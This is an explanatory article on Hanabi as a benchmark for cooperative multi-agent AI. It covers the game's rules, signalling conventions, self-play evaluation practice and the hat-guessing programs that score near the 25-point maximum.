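# Hanabi as a Benchmark for Cooperative AI, and the Problem of Near-Perfect Scores

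## Hanabi's rules and why it became a test of cooperation

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who can see everyone's cards except their own. The players share a single score and may talk about the cards only by giving a limited number of hints. The French designer Antoine Bauza created the game, which first appeared in 2010 and won the Spiel des Jahres, the most prestigious prize for board games, in 2013. Since 2019 AI researchers have used it as a benchmark, a shared task for comparing programs, to test how well agents cooperate when they know different things and can tell each other little.

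The maximum score in Hanabi is 25 points, and within about two years the best agents averaged more than 24.6 when playing with copies of themselves. Scores this close to the maximum create a ceiling effect, in which agents can score almost the same even if they still differ. What researchers can still learn from a Hanabi score then depends partly on details of the rules.

### The rules

The deck has 50 cards in five colours: red, green, blue, yellow and white. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and a single 5. In a game of two or three, players hold five cards each; in a game of four or five, they hold four. They hold them facing outward, so that only the others can read them. The team tries to build one stack per colour on the table, in order from 1 to 5. It starts with three life tokens and eight hint tokens, and eight is also the most hint tokens it can have. (Some papers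 say "information token" for "hint token".)

On each turn a player must give a hint, discard a card or play a card.

To give a hint, a player uses up one hint token, picks a teammate and names one colour or one rank, then points out every card in that teammate's hand that matches. An example in van den Bergh's thesis *Hanabi* (2015) has John holding two 1s (one red, one white), two 4s (one green, one white) and the green 5. Mary may point out the 5, the two green cards, or the two 1s. She may not point out just one of the 1s. She also may not tell John that he has no blue cards, because a hint has to match at least one card. Goodman's *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* (2019) reports that the first editions were ambiguous about this last rule and that Bauza explained in 2010 that he had not meant to forbid hints that match no cards, but that the official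 rulebook has forbidden them since at least 2014. This matters for old results because at least one very high five-player score from 2017 (24.92 on average) relied on the looser rule.

Discarding takes a card out of the game and gives the team back one hint token. A team that already has all eight tokens may not discard. A player may play a card without knowing anything about it. If it is the next card in its colour's sequence, it joins that colour's stack, and a 5 that completes a stack also returns a hint token. Otherwise, the card goes to the discard pile, and the team loses a life and gets no token back. After a play or a discard, the player draws a new card.

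The game ends at once when the team completes all five stacks or loses its third life. Otherwise, after someone draws the last card, every player, including that one, takes one more turn and the game ends. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, from 0 to 25, but a team that loses its third life scores 0. In much of the early research, such teams kept their points, so average scores from different papers are not always comparable.

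Some shuffles make a score of 25 impossible however well the team plays. Van den Bergh imagines a deck with all fifteen 1s at the bottom. Nobody can play a card successfully until the first 1 is drawn, and by then at most 14 cards remain in the deck. Each successful play draws one of them, and the final round adds at most one play per player. Even if they knew the order of the whole deck, five players could score at most 19, and two players at most 16. Such a shuffle is extremely unlikely, but its existence means the best achievable average is below 25, by an amount the example does not establish.

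### Twenty-nine hints

To tell each other everything, teammates would have to convey both the colour and the rank of every card. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, the paper that proposed the game as a benchmark, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) counted how many hints a team can give on the way to a full score.

In a perfect two-player game, the players start with eight hint tokens and gain four more by completing stacks. The fifth completed stack ends the game, so its token can't be used. Any other tokens must come from discards. When the deck runs out, the players hold ten of the 50 cards, so they have already played or discarded 40. Each player can play one more card in the final round, so at least 23 of those 40 cards must have been successful plays. That leaves at most 17 discards.

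8 + 4 + 17 = 29

For p players with h cards each, the same count gives 37 − p(h − 1) hints, which is 25 for three or four players and 22 for five. *Hanabi II* (MIT ESP, 2023), a class handout, also gives 25 for three players.

Describing 25 cards fully, one fact about one card at a time, would take 50 hints. Literal play needs somewhat fewer, because one hint can touch several cards and a player often needs only one of the two facts. At the start of the game, for example, every 1 is playable whatever its colour, which is why most games open with hints about 1s. Real games will usually allow fewer than the maximum of 29 hints, since a misplayed card is discarded without returning a token. The team also has to spend some hints protecting cards that nobody should play yet, because each colour has only one 5, and a team that discards both 2s of a colour loses four points for good. According to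 the MIT handout's estimate, players without agreed conventions find it hard to score above 20.

So good players use a hint to communicate more than its literal content. A convention is a team's shared understanding of what extra meaning an action has.

### One inference and one finesse

Bard and colleagues show how this works in a four-player position. Player 0 is to move, followed by Players 1, 2 and 3. The yellow stack has reached 2, the white stack has reached 1, and red and blue have not started. Both green 2s are already in the discard pile.

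Player 1 holds a red 1, which would be good to play now, and a yellow 1, which is useless. If Player 0 points out the 1s, Player 1 will not know which to play. Suppose Player 0 says "red" instead. Three of the ten red cards in the deck are 1s, so before Player 1 looks at anyone else's hand, the literal hint implies only about a three in ten chance that the card is playable. But Player 1 can also consider why Player 0 chose this hint. Player 2 holds a blue 1, and a hint about that card would have been useful. Player 0 would pass up that hint only if the red card were worth playing immediately, so it must be the red 1. Player 1 may also infer that another card in the hand is probably a 1 that cannot be played, because naming the rank would have been the more obvious way to point out a 1.

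The second example is what players call a finesse. Player 2 also holds a red 2, which is not yet playable because the red stack is empty. Player 0 still tells Player 2, "you have a 2".

Player 2 takes this to mean that the card is playable. The white 2 is the only 2 that can currently be played, so Player 2 wrongly concludes that the card is the white 2 and plans to play it. Player 1, whose turn comes first, sees the red 2 and foresees the mistake, as Player 0 could have. Assuming Player 0 was not careless, Player 1 reasons that the red 2 must become playable before Player 2's turn, and that only Player 1 can make that happen. Player 1 therefore concludes that they hold the red 1, in a position both players would think of, such as the most recently drawn card, and plays that card blind. Player 2 then plays the supposed white 2, which goes on the red stack.

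The team has used one token and scored two points. If Player 1 had missed the idea, the team would have lost a life and one of its two red 2s, so the move depends on the partner understanding it. The 2019 release announcement, *A Cooperative Benchmark*, describes a version of the move that uses no token. A teammate who knows that the red 2 is valuable discards one on purpose, and the only sensible explanation is that you are holding the other one.

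In *Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination*, Hu, Sokota and colleagues (2022) generalised the idea. A self-explaining deviation is an action that looks like a blunder under the team's usual convention, which prompts a teammate to look for the special circumstance that would make it sensible. The researchers also tested existing agents in three-player games. Three kinds of agent trained without human data never made a finesse on their own. A fourth, trained to imitate human games, made a single finesse across 1,183 positions where one would have worked.

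### One reward, several points of view

Researchers model Hanabi as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). The state consists of the order of the deck, all the hands, the stacks and the tokens. Each agent observes only part of the state and can't see its own cards or the order of the deck. The agents' actions change the state according to the rules, and all agents receive the same reward of one point for each card they add to a stack.

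A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action from what it has seen so far. Formally, it assigns a probability to each legal action given the agent's whole history of observations and actions. The team looks for the set of policies, one per seat, with the highest expected return:

J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here rₜ is the reward at turn t, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. A γ below 1 makes later points count slightly less. If γ is 1, J is the average score, provided that losing the third life brings a negative reward equal to the points scored so far.

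Players have few choices on a turn. A two-player game allows at most ten hints, five discards and five plays, and even a five-player game has only 48 actions. The hidden cards make the game large. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) puts the number of possible deals of the players' hands in a five-player game at about 2⁹⁰.

An agent forms a belief, which is a probability distribution over the cards it cannot see, given what has happened in the game. Hu, Sokota and colleagues compute this belief in two steps. They start with every possible hand and remove those that contradict the hints, then remove those that would have led the other players to make different moves. The second step expresses the reasoning about "red" in the example above as a calculation, and it requires knowing the other players' policies. If an agent is wrong about its partner's policy, it may well rule out the hand it is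 holding.

Unlike Hanabi, chess, Go and two-player poker are zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. In a zero-sum game, an agent can aim for an equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Even if there are several equilibria, they are interchangeable, and playing one's part in any of them guarantees a minimum result against any opponent. Hanabi offers no such guarantee. It has very poor equilibria, such as one in which nobody gives informative hints and nobody pays attention to hints, so no single player can improve the score by starting to do either. It also has good equilibria that are incompatible with each other. Bard and colleagues trained the same learning algorithm several times and got agents with similar scores but quite different conventions. One agent used colour hints to indicate that the partner's fourth card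 was safe to discard, while another used the choice of colour to indicate which card to play.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to a toy game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers, and they get 1 point if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise. They can only guess, so they average 0.1. Suppose one lever is now worth only 0.9. Two agents that train together will settle on one of the nine levers still worth 1 and score the full point every time. But agents from separate training runs will each have settled on their own lever, so when paired they match about one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. They would have scored 0.9 if both had chosen the odd lever.

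The first of these results comes from self-play, in which copies of one agent, or agents that trained together, fill all the seats. The second comes from cross-play, which puts agents that trained separately on one team. In the lever game, the choices that are best in self-play do very badly in cross-play, and no amount of self-play would reveal this failure.

### How it became a benchmark

Research on Hanabi programs began in 2015, when Osawa's *Solving hanabi* compared several strategies for two players and found that the best one simulated the game from the partner's point of view. According to Goodman's summary, it scored 15.9, against 14.5 for simple rules. *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (2015) instead borrowed a trick from mathematical puzzles about guessing the colour of one's own hat, so that a single hint carried information for all four teammates. Its better strategy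 reached a perfect 25 points in over 75 percent of simulated five-player games. This strategy worked only if every player used the same code, but it often played perfectly four years before anyone proposed Hanabi as a frontier for AI.

The first competition followed in 2018, at a conference on computational intelligence and games in Maastricht. Walton-Rivers, Williams and Bartle explain in *The 2018 Hanabi competition* that the game was a practical choice because players take turns, the rules are simple, and the game already includes a way to communicate, so researchers need not invent one. The competition had two tracks. In the mirror track, each program played 1,000 games with copies of itself. Goodman's program, which searched through possible continuations of the game, averaged 20.57 points, and a list of rules tuned by a genetic algorithm averaged 17.52. In the mixed track, each program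 joined a team of copies of one of seven other programs, without being told which. Goodman's program, now with an added model of its partners, averaged 13.24, and the list of rules averaged 12.85.

The three-point gap between them had almost disappeared. Part of the reason must be the partners. Goodman's entry averaged 18.71 with the most helpful of the seven and 3.48 with one that kept playing cards on little evidence. The score varied by about fifteen points across partners but by less than half a point between entrants, so the mixed result is hard to read as a ranking of the entrants.

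In February 2019, a group mostly from DeepMind and Google Brain published *The Hanabi Challenge*, together with the Hanabi Learning Environment, an open-source program that runs the game and provides each agent with the information it is allowed to see. Each turn takes around a tenth of a millisecond, which suits methods that learn from very large numbers of games. By default, the information also includes everything that past hints have established about the agent's own cards, so remembering hints is not part of the test.

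Bard and colleagues built their case on theory of mind, the human ability to reason about other people's beliefs and intentions. Their evidence is how people play. Beginners start hinting at playable cards in their first game, and they confidently play cards they know only half of because they assume the hint had a purpose. In their guides, experienced players justify conventions by what one player will think another meant. Bard and colleagues admit that this is hard to quantify, but their description of human play is convincing.

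The claim that Hanabi requires theory of mind is less convincing for programs. The 2015 hat-guessing strategy followed a fixed code and did not require reasoning about anyone's intentions. One type of learned agent that never made a finesse averages around 24 points in self-play. A high self-play score is evidence of a good code, which a team can arrive at without anything much like theory of mind.

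"The Hanabi Challenge" sets two challenges. The first, which it calls "likely easier", is to learn through self-play a set of policies that scores well together, as a human team might by agreeing on everything beforehand. The second is ad-hoc team play, in which the agent joins partners it has never met and who may follow any method. The paper suggests letting the agent watch ten of its partners' games first, so that it has some chance to pick up their conventions.

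Even the easier task was hard. "The Hanabi Challenge" predicted that learning agents would get stuck in poor equilibria, and in its two-player experiments roughly a third of the independent runs stalled below 15 points. It also identified a problem with how such agents usually explore, which is to try a different action occasionally and see whether it raises the score. A new signal doesn't help until the partner has learned to read it, so a promising convention looks like a mistake at first. These difficulties grew with more players. Even with two, the main learning agent needed 20 billion moves to reach an average score of 22.73, equivalent to 166 million hours of human play according to the release announcement.

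The researchers expected ad-hoc play to be even harder than self-play. Their self-play agents scored close to zero when they played with agents from other training runs, and the announcement warned that solving self-play would "only be the beginning".

The first of these expectations did not last long, but the second has held up much better. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) still treats unfamiliar partners as the difficult part of Hanabi. It calls the game a standard benchmark for zero-shot coordination, in which agents trained independently by the same method must play well together without practice. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) uses models of human players as the partners, and *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) has language models play the game. The version of Hanabi in *Training Generalizable Collaborative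 Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) has only three colours and three ranks, so its scores cannot be compared with those on the 25-point scale.

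## Running and reporting a self-play test

In a self-play test, one agent fills every seat, and the result is its average score over many games. Bard and colleagues proposed a standard procedure in 2019 so that researchers could compare learning methods fairly. Later papers have followed it unevenly, and two published averages often differ for reasons that have little to do with how well the agents play.

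### The 2019 protocol

The tester first chooses the number of players. Games with two, three, four and five players count as separate tests, and an average over all four can hide large differences between them. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (Grooten, Poot and colleagues, 2022) reports a single average of about 18.2 for Rainbow, one of the learning agents from 2019, whose scores ranged from 20.64 with two players to 15.26 with five.

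Bard and colleagues offer two options for the training budget. In the sample-limited regime, an agent may train for at most 100 million steps, where a step is one turn by any player. (If a game is under way when the agent reaches the limit, the agent may finish it.) They chose this limit from Rainbow's learning curves, so that existing methods could reach a decent score within it. Grooten and colleagues proved that no game can last more than 89 turns, so 100 million turns is still at least 1.1 million games.

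The unlimited regime has no cap on time or computing power, but researchers should state how much they used. Computing budgets can differ greatly between the two regimes. Rainbow's 100 million steps took about seven days on one graphics processor. The main learning agent used at least 30 learners, each trained for 20 billion steps, which took an estimated 100 years of processor time in total.

Training involves chance, so the same method started from a different random seed produces a different agent. Under the protocol, researchers report the run with the highest average score at the end of training, measured when the agent has stopped exploring and always takes the action it rates highest. They also publish the training curves of all the other runs, so that readers can see how unusual the best one was.

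It is safest to choose the best run on one set of games and measure it on another. A run that comes first out of twenty probably had some lucky shuffles, and measuring it on the same games would count that luck as skill. For their charts, Bard and colleagues picked the agent with the best training score and had it play 1,000 test games.

The protocol's minimum is 1,000 games per agent, and Bard and colleagues expected that number to rise as improvements became smaller. For most agents, playing more games takes little extra time. Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *JaxMARL*, measured about 2,100 turns per second in the original Hanabi software with players that move at random. At that speed, 10,000 games take at most seven minutes, plus the time the agent needs to choose its moves. That extra time is likely to be a serious obstacle only for agents that search during play.

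Finally, the researchers publish the mean score, the standard deviation, a histogram of scores and the perfect-game rate, along with the computing power and running time. They include the perfect-game rate because it can rank agents differently from the mean. In the two-player results from 2019, a hand-written program called SmartBot had a slightly higher mean than another called FireFlower (22.99 against 22.56), but FireFlower played perfect games far more often (52.6 percent against 29.6 percent). FireFlower's creator had designed it to aim for perfect games, even if that lowered its average score somewhat.

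The amount of computing power used matters more as scores approach 25. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports new best results for every number of players. There were few points left to gain, but the two-player result took about a hundredth of the computing power of the previous best.

### Standard deviation and standard error

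The standard deviation measures how much single games vary around the average. If n games have scores x₁ to xₙ and a mean of x̄, it is

s = √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ]

The standard error measures how much the average itself would typically vary if the tester repeated the whole test with n new games:

SE = s / √n

Suppose an agent's scores have a standard deviation of 1.1 points. After 1,000 games, the standard error is 1.1 / 31.6, or about 0.035, so the agent's true average probably lies within two standard errors, or 0.07 points, of the measured one. Halving the standard error takes four times as many games, and reducing it to 0.01 would take about 12,100 games. Some recent tests use far fewer games than the protocol's minimum. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* averages each of its Hanabi results over 50 games, which makes the standard error about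 4.5 times as large as it would be with 1,000.

Papers often print a second number after the average score, and it is worth checking whether that number is a standard deviation or a standard error. The protocol asks for the standard deviation, but the results table in the same paper gives standard errors. The table lists the main learning agent's two-player score as 22.73 (0.12). With 1,000 games, a standard error of 0.12 means that individual game scores had a standard deviation of about 3.8 points.

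A standard error calculated from test games also leaves out the luck of training. Grooten and colleagues trained five agents with the same algorithm, played 1,000 games with each, and reported 23.72 ± 0.04 for all 5,000 games together. (Their agents could see their own cards, so the score is not comparable with ordinary Hanabi.) The 0.04 describes how precisely 5,000 games measure those five agents. Predicting how a sixth would do requires knowing how much the five averages differ. Rutherford and colleagues report 24.18 ± 0.04 for one of their algorithms, but they calculated their error bars from ten training runs, so their 0.04 reflects differences between runs.

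### Best runs and average runs

Many papers report an average over training runs, although the protocol is to report the best run. The difference can be larger than the improvements researchers are arguing about. Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (*Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners*, 2020) trained five two-player Rainbow agents with the architecture and settings from 2019. In self-play, the agents scored 17.79, 18.13, 18.70, 18.95 and 19.19. The method's score is 19.19 under the best-run rule and 18.55 when averaged over runs.

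Neither figure matches the 20.64 that Bard and colleagues published for Rainbow. The standard errors are 0.13 or less, so luck with the shuffles can't explain a gap of almost a point and a half. Luck in training might explain it if the earlier group tried more runs, and so might an unnoticed difference in the set-up.

A paper can reasonably report either its best run or the average of its runs. The best run shows how strong a team the method can produce, and the average shows what another researcher can expect from a single run. But the best of fifty runs will usually beat the best of five, even with the same method. The 100-million-step limit applies to each agent and does not restrict the number of runs, so a best-run score means little unless the paper also reports the number of runs.

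### Strict and lenient scoring

Under the official rule, a team that loses its third life scores 0 points. Canaan and colleagues call this "strict scoring", and they use "lenient scoring" for the older practice of letting the team keep its points. The 2018 competition used lenient scoring, which Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) call "partial" in *The Convention Gap*.

A team that has played 21 cards when it loses its third life scores 0 under strict scoring and 21 under lenient scoring. If this happens in one game out of 100, the strict average is 0.21 points lower than the lenient average for the same games.

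The scoring rule also affects how many games a test needs. Suppose the other 99 games all score 24. The lenient average is 23.97 with a standard deviation of about 0.3, and the strict average is 23.76 with a standard deviation of about 2.4. Because of that single zero, the strict test needs 64 times as many games to reach the same standard error. Real scores vary more than this, so the difference will usually be smaller, but rare losses still account for much of the uncertainty in a strict average. If authors publish the share of games lost on the third life and the average number of cards played in those games, anyone can convert one score into the other.

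However, the conversion only rescores games already played, and an agent trained under the other rule might have played them differently. For example, a team might have 21 points and one life left on the last turn of the game. Under lenient scoring, the player should try any card that might fit, because failure loses no points. Under strict scoring, failure loses all 21 points and success gains one, so the attempt is worthwhile only if the card has more than a 21 in 22 chance (about 95 percent) of fitting.

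The choice of scoring rule matters a great deal for weak agents and early in training, when a strict score can stay at zero while the agent improves. Grooten and colleagues therefore also tracked the number of successfully played cards, which is the same as the lenient score. Their agents quickly learned to play about five cards a game while still losing all three lives and scoring nothing. Bard and colleagues thought the choice might matter relatively little in self-play, where partners do not misread each other, and this is plausible for strong agents that rarely lose.

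### Hints that touch no card

In 2017, a program by Bouzy that relied on hints that match no card averaged 24.92 in five-player games. Bard and colleagues report that it scored perfectly in 92 percent of games.

Bouzy's looser rule gives an advantage to a team that uses its hints as a code. Because there are five colours and five ranks, a player can always choose among ten hints for each teammate, or 40 in a five-player game. Under the standard rule, the choice depends on the cards. A four-card hand allows at most eight different hints, if all the colours and ranks differ, and as few as three, if it holds, say, three red 1s and a red 2. The player therefore has at most 32 hints to choose from, often fewer, and the code has to work with whichever are legal at that moment.

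The best five-player program in the 2019 comparison averaged 24.89 under the standard rule. Bouzy's program averaged 0.03 points more, but under a looser rule that favours it, so the higher score does not show that it plays better.

### Software and its settings

Google DeepMind's Hanabi Learning Environment is still the reference that other software has to match, but its repository, *hanabi_learning_environment* (2019), is archived and was last updated in February 2023.

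JaxMARL is a newer library that runs many games at once on a graphics processor. Rutherford and colleagues ran 10,000 games in parallel with random moves and measured about five million turns per second, more than 2,000 times the speed of the original software. To test whether the rules agree, they took the recorded moves of 10,000 games that trained agents had played in the original software, replayed them in JaxMARL, and got the same states and scores. They also ran the trained agents in JaxMARL and found similar average scores. A tester can therefore be fairly confident that the two libraries implement the same game. JaxMARL is still available as an installable package, and *JaxAHT* (2026), a library for testing agents with unfamiliar partners, uses its version of Hanabi.

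*JaxAHT* also includes a miniature game with three colours and three ranks. *JaxAHT* lists its maximum score as 8, but three stacks of three cards should give 9, so the maximum needs checking.

PettingZoo, a widely used collection of multi-agent environments, includes a version of Hanabi that has relied on the OpenSpiel library since version 5. Users can change the number of colours, ranks, players, cards in hand, hint tokens and life tokens. The documentation describes strict scoring, in which a losing team's last reward cancels all the points it has collected. Users can accidentally run a non-standard game in several ways. The default hand size is five cards, which is right for two or three players, so anyone testing four or five players has to set it to four. The documentation's recipe for the full game also lists the hand size twice, the second time as 2.

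The easiest setting to miss is what the agent can observe. PettingZoo offers three options. With "minimal", the agent sees what a human player would see. With "card_knowledge", it also gets the record of past hints, including what each card cannot be. With "seer", it sees its own cards, which removes the central difficulty of the game. The default is "card_knowledge", but the example at the top of the documentation uses "minimal", so a tester who copies the example runs a different test from one who keeps the default.

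Bard and colleagues also give agents a record of past hints by default, because people find remembering cards an uninteresting distraction. This record takes up 350 of the 658 numbers in each observation in PettingZoo's standard two-player game. Rainbow has no memory of earlier turns beyond the last action, so without the record it would have no direct access to older hints. A paper's description of the test is therefore incomplete without the observation setting.

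Two versions of the same agent can behave differently even when the game is identical. Canaan and colleagues rewrote seven simple rule-based agents from the competition's Java software to run in DeepMind's software. One agent scored 15.77 in the Java version and 15.76 in DeepMind's, but another, based on van den Bergh's rules, scored 13.39 and 16.12. The researchers suspected that the difference came from details that short descriptions leave out, such as whether an agent uses what a hint rules out, or how it chooses between two equally good hints.

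A short test can easily miss small discrepancies of this kind. Fukushima and colleagues rewrote five agents with published two-player scores, and in 100 games each, all five came within two standard errors of those scores. They then ran 1,000 more games per agent, and Van den Bergh's agent now averaged 0.3 points below its published score, a gap of about three standard errors.

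## Rule-based programs that pack advice for every player into one hint

The program that averaged 24.89 with five players in the 2019 comparison used rules written by hand, with no machine learning. The rules built on the hat-guessing method of 2015.

### From hats to hints

In the puzzle behind the method, five people wear red or blue hats, and each can see every hat but their own. They guess their own colours aloud, one after another. The first speaker can't know their own colour, so they use their guess as a signal, saying "blue" if they see an odd number of blue hats and "red" otherwise. The other four always guess correctly, because each counts the blue hats they can see, leaving out the first speaker's, and works out whether their own hat must be blue for the total to match the signal.

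In *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display*, Cox and colleagues extended the hat puzzle to eight colours by numbering them 0 to 7 and using the remainder after division by 8 in place of odd and even. In five-player Hanabi, each player's hand replaces a hat, and its number stands for a piece of advice. Each number also has its own hint.

| Number | Advice to a partner | Hint that announces this number |
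|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play first card | Rank hint to first partner |
| 1 | Play second card | Rank hint to second partner |
| 2 | Play third card | Rank hint to third partner |
| 3 | Play fourth card | Rank hint to fourth partner |
| 4 | Discard first card | Colour hint to first partner |
| 5 | Discard second card | Colour hint to second partner |
| 6 | Discard third card | Colour hint to third partner |
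| 7 | Discard fourth card | Colour hint to fourth partner |

The hinter may name any colour or rank in the chosen partner's hand, so all eight hints are always legal.

All players use the same list of priorities to decide the advice for each hand. The first choice is to play a 5 if one is playable, and the second is to play the playable card with the lowest rank. If no card is playable, the advice is to discard a dead card, meaning one identical to a card already on a stack. If there is no dead card, the advice is to discard the highest-ranked card the team can do without, or the first card if the team needs them all.

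Suppose the four partners, in turn order, should get advice 3, 0, 6 and 2. The hinter adds these numbers and gets 11, which leaves 3 when divided by 8, so the hinter gives the fourth partner a rank hint. The third partner now knows that the remainder is 3. They can see the other partners' hands and work out their advice, which adds up to 3 + 0 + 2 = 5. Their own number must therefore be 3 − 5 = −2, which is 6 modulo 8, so their advice is to discard their third card. The other partners do the same:

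- First partner: 3 − (0 + 6 + 2) = −5, which is 3 modulo 8
- Second partner: 3 − (3 + 6 + 2) = −8, which is 0 modulo 8
- Fourth partner: 3 − (3 + 0 + 6) = −6, which is 2 modulo 8

The team has spent one hint token, and all four partners know what to do.

Advice can go out of date before a player acts on it. If two partners each hold a red 2, the hint may tell both to play it, and the second attempt will fail. Players therefore follow advice to play only if nobody has played a card since the hint, or if teammates have played just one and the team has made fewer than two errors. Otherwise they give a new hint if a token is available, and discard if not. After two errors, the team plays only cards that are certain to fit, so it never loses its third life. This strategy averaged 23.00 points over a million simulated games and scored 25 in about 16 percent of them.

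### Sending the cards instead of the advice

Cox and colleagues' stronger method, the information strategy, uses the same sums, but the numbers describe cards. For every card in every hand, the players keep a table of the 25 colour and rank combinations and cross out those that public information rules out. Each hint concerns one card per hand, the one most likely to be playable according to an estimate that every player can calculate.

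The players then divide that card's remaining possibilities into eight numbered sets. In one example, a card has 16 possibilities, three of them dead 1s. The number 0 covers the dead 1s, 1 to 6 each identify a single card, and 7 covers the other seven. A player who receives a 7 needs another hint. No set of useful cards has more than eight members, so two hints are always enough to identify a useful card.

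The tables must contain only public information, or the players would divide the possibilities differently. For example, if you can see a partner's yellow 5, you know you don't hold it. But your partner can't see that card, so they don't know you have ruled it out, and the yellow 5 stays in the table for your cards. You may still use your private knowledge when you choose a move.

The information strategy never misplays a card, and it averaged 24.68 points. Cox and colleagues also simulated cheats who looked at their own cards and chose their moves by the same rules. The cheats averaged 24.87, only 0.19 points more. Cox and colleagues asked whether any legal strategy could do better than the cheats.

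Jeff Wu's program WTFWThat, which extends the information strategy, narrowly beat the cheating programs with a score of 24.89. It could beat them because they followed fairly simple rules and did not play perfectly.

The blog post *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* (2018) describes Wu's improvements. Cox and colleagues' players distinguish only two hints per partner, colour and rank. Wu's program distinguishes at least three: a colour hint that touches the partner's first card, a rank hint that touches it, and a hint that misses it. The third kind is always possible, because the deck has at most three copies of any card, so the four cards in a hand can't all be identical. If everyone knows that the hand contains both another colour and another rank, the program can also distinguish colour hints that miss the first card from rank hints that miss it, which makes four. A hint in a five-player game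 can then convey 12 to 16 different numbers instead of eight.

Wu's program also chooses what to tell each partner. If a partner doesn't know of a playable card in their hand, the program answers yes-or-no questions about which cards are playable. It can also narrow down a card's identity by sorting the possibilities into as many groups as the remaining numbers allow and indicating which group the card is in. Sixteen numbers are enough to answer four yes-or-no questions, so a single hint can tell every partner which of their four cards are playable.

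### The 2019 scores

Bard and colleagues compared WTFWThat with three other hand-written programs. The table gives average scores, with perfect-game rates in brackets.

| Program | Two players | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | 22.99 (29.6%) | 23.12 (13.8%) | 22.19 (2.1%) | 20.25 (0.004%) |
| FireFlower | 22.56 (52.6%) | 21.05 (40.2%) | 21.78 (26.5%) | not tested |
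| HatBot | not tested | not tested | not tested | 22.56 (14.7%) |
| WTFWThat | 19.45 (0.28%) | 24.20 (49.1%) | 24.83 (87.2%) | 24.89 (91.5%) |

HatBot follows Cox and colleagues' advice strategy, but its average score is 0.44 points, or about seven standard errors, below the average they reported. Bard and colleagues do not explain the difference.

SmartBot and FireFlower use conventions closer to those of human players. SmartBot keeps track of what everyone knows about each hand. If it works out from the other hands that one of its cards is playable, it plays the card before a partner wastes a hint on it. It can also take risks with uncertain cards. With three or more players, taking risks produces more perfect games but a lower average score, so Bard and colleagues allowed it only in two-player games.

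FireFlower usually treats a hint as a request to play a card, giving priority to newer cards. Before moving, it considers each possible action and its partner's likely replies, and estimates how good the resulting position would be. It also deliberately discards a card to tell a partner that they hold another copy of it.

WTFWThat had the highest average score with three, four and five players and the lowest with two. An improved version has since averaged 22.52 with two players, which is still below SmartBot's average, and 24.79 with three, 24.94 with four and 24.92 with five.

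### Why the code needs a crowd

Adding a player helps the code because the hinter can address another person, and so has more hints to choose from, and because another person decodes each hint. With two players, only one person decodes each hint, so adding up the advice saves nothing.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Suppose the code distinguishes four hints per partner, the most in Wu's scheme as the blog post describes it. With p players, a hint can announce 4(p − 1) different numbers, and each of the p − 1 partners recovers a whole number from it. The hint therefore delivers

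(p − 1) × log₂[4(p − 1)] bits.

| Players | Numbers a hint can announce | Bits per hint | Most hints in a perfect game | Most bits in a perfect game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 29 | 58 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 25 | 150 |
| 4 | 12 | 10.8 | 25 | 269 |
| 5 | 16 | 16 | 22 | 352 |

Identifying one card among 25 equally likely possibilities takes about 4.6 bits, so identifying 25 cards takes about 116 bits. By this measure, only the two-player team has too little capacity. The calculation is crude, because players don't need to identify every card exactly and it leaves out the literal content of hints, but it fits the pattern in the scores.

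The talk *Playing Near-Optimally or Learning by Reinforcement?* (Bouzy, 2017) shows the same pattern more starkly, with results from 10,000 games for each of Cox and colleagues' strategies at every team size. Bouzy used the looser rule, under which a player can choose from ten different hints for each partner. Naming any of the 25 kinds of card with one hint requires at least 25 possible hints, and therefore at least three partners. With standard hand sizes, the information strategy averaged 24.7 with five players, 24.6 with four, 18.9 with three and 6.7 with two. A much simpler program, which treats any card a hint touches as playable unless proven otherwise, averaged 15.8 with two players.

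The advice strategy did better than the information strategy in small teams, scoring 17.8 with two players and 23.8 with three. Its score fell to 22.6 with five, probably because advice goes out of date as more teammates take their turns, while a card's color and number don't change.

### High scores without reading intentions

Programs using a fixed code had come close to the maximum score with three to five players before learned agents could compete. The better of the two learning agents that Bard and colleagues tested at every team size averaged 16.80 with five players, eight points below WTFWThat. In 2022, Grooten and colleagues still listed WTFWThat, which by then also searched during play, as the record holder for three, four and five players. Showing progress at these team sizes therefore requires a comparison with WTFWThat, because a learned agent that averages 24.5 with five players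 could be the best of its kind and still play worse than a program written before the benchmark existed.

These scores are poor evidence of theory of mind. In the worked example, the third partner subtracts 5 from 3 and would get the same answer if the hinter had no intentions.

*Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2020) describes theory of mind as the ability to interpret others' actions and to act in a way that informs others. Hat-guessing programs do both, and the information strategy also separates what everyone knows from what only some players know. But any two machines that share a cipher also meet this definition, so it is too broad to pick out the reasoning about intentions that Bard and colleagues saw in human beginners.

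Players using a hat code agree before the game on what their hints will mean. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) uses formal logic to analyse a related case. In its three-player example, a player can learn that they hold a 1 from a hint given to another player, but only if they know the hinter's strategy.

Researchers therefore need more than the score to test theory of mind. *LLM-Hanabi* (2025) tests a language model by asking it to explain why a teammate gave it a hint and how it expects a teammate to understand the hints it gives.

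### Learning the code and meeting strangers

Bard and colleagues regarded the hat-guessing programs' scores as showing what is possible in Hanabi, rather than how well people play. Their challenge was for an agent to learn a good strategy from the rules alone, whereas Cox and Wu had devised their programs' strategies themselves.

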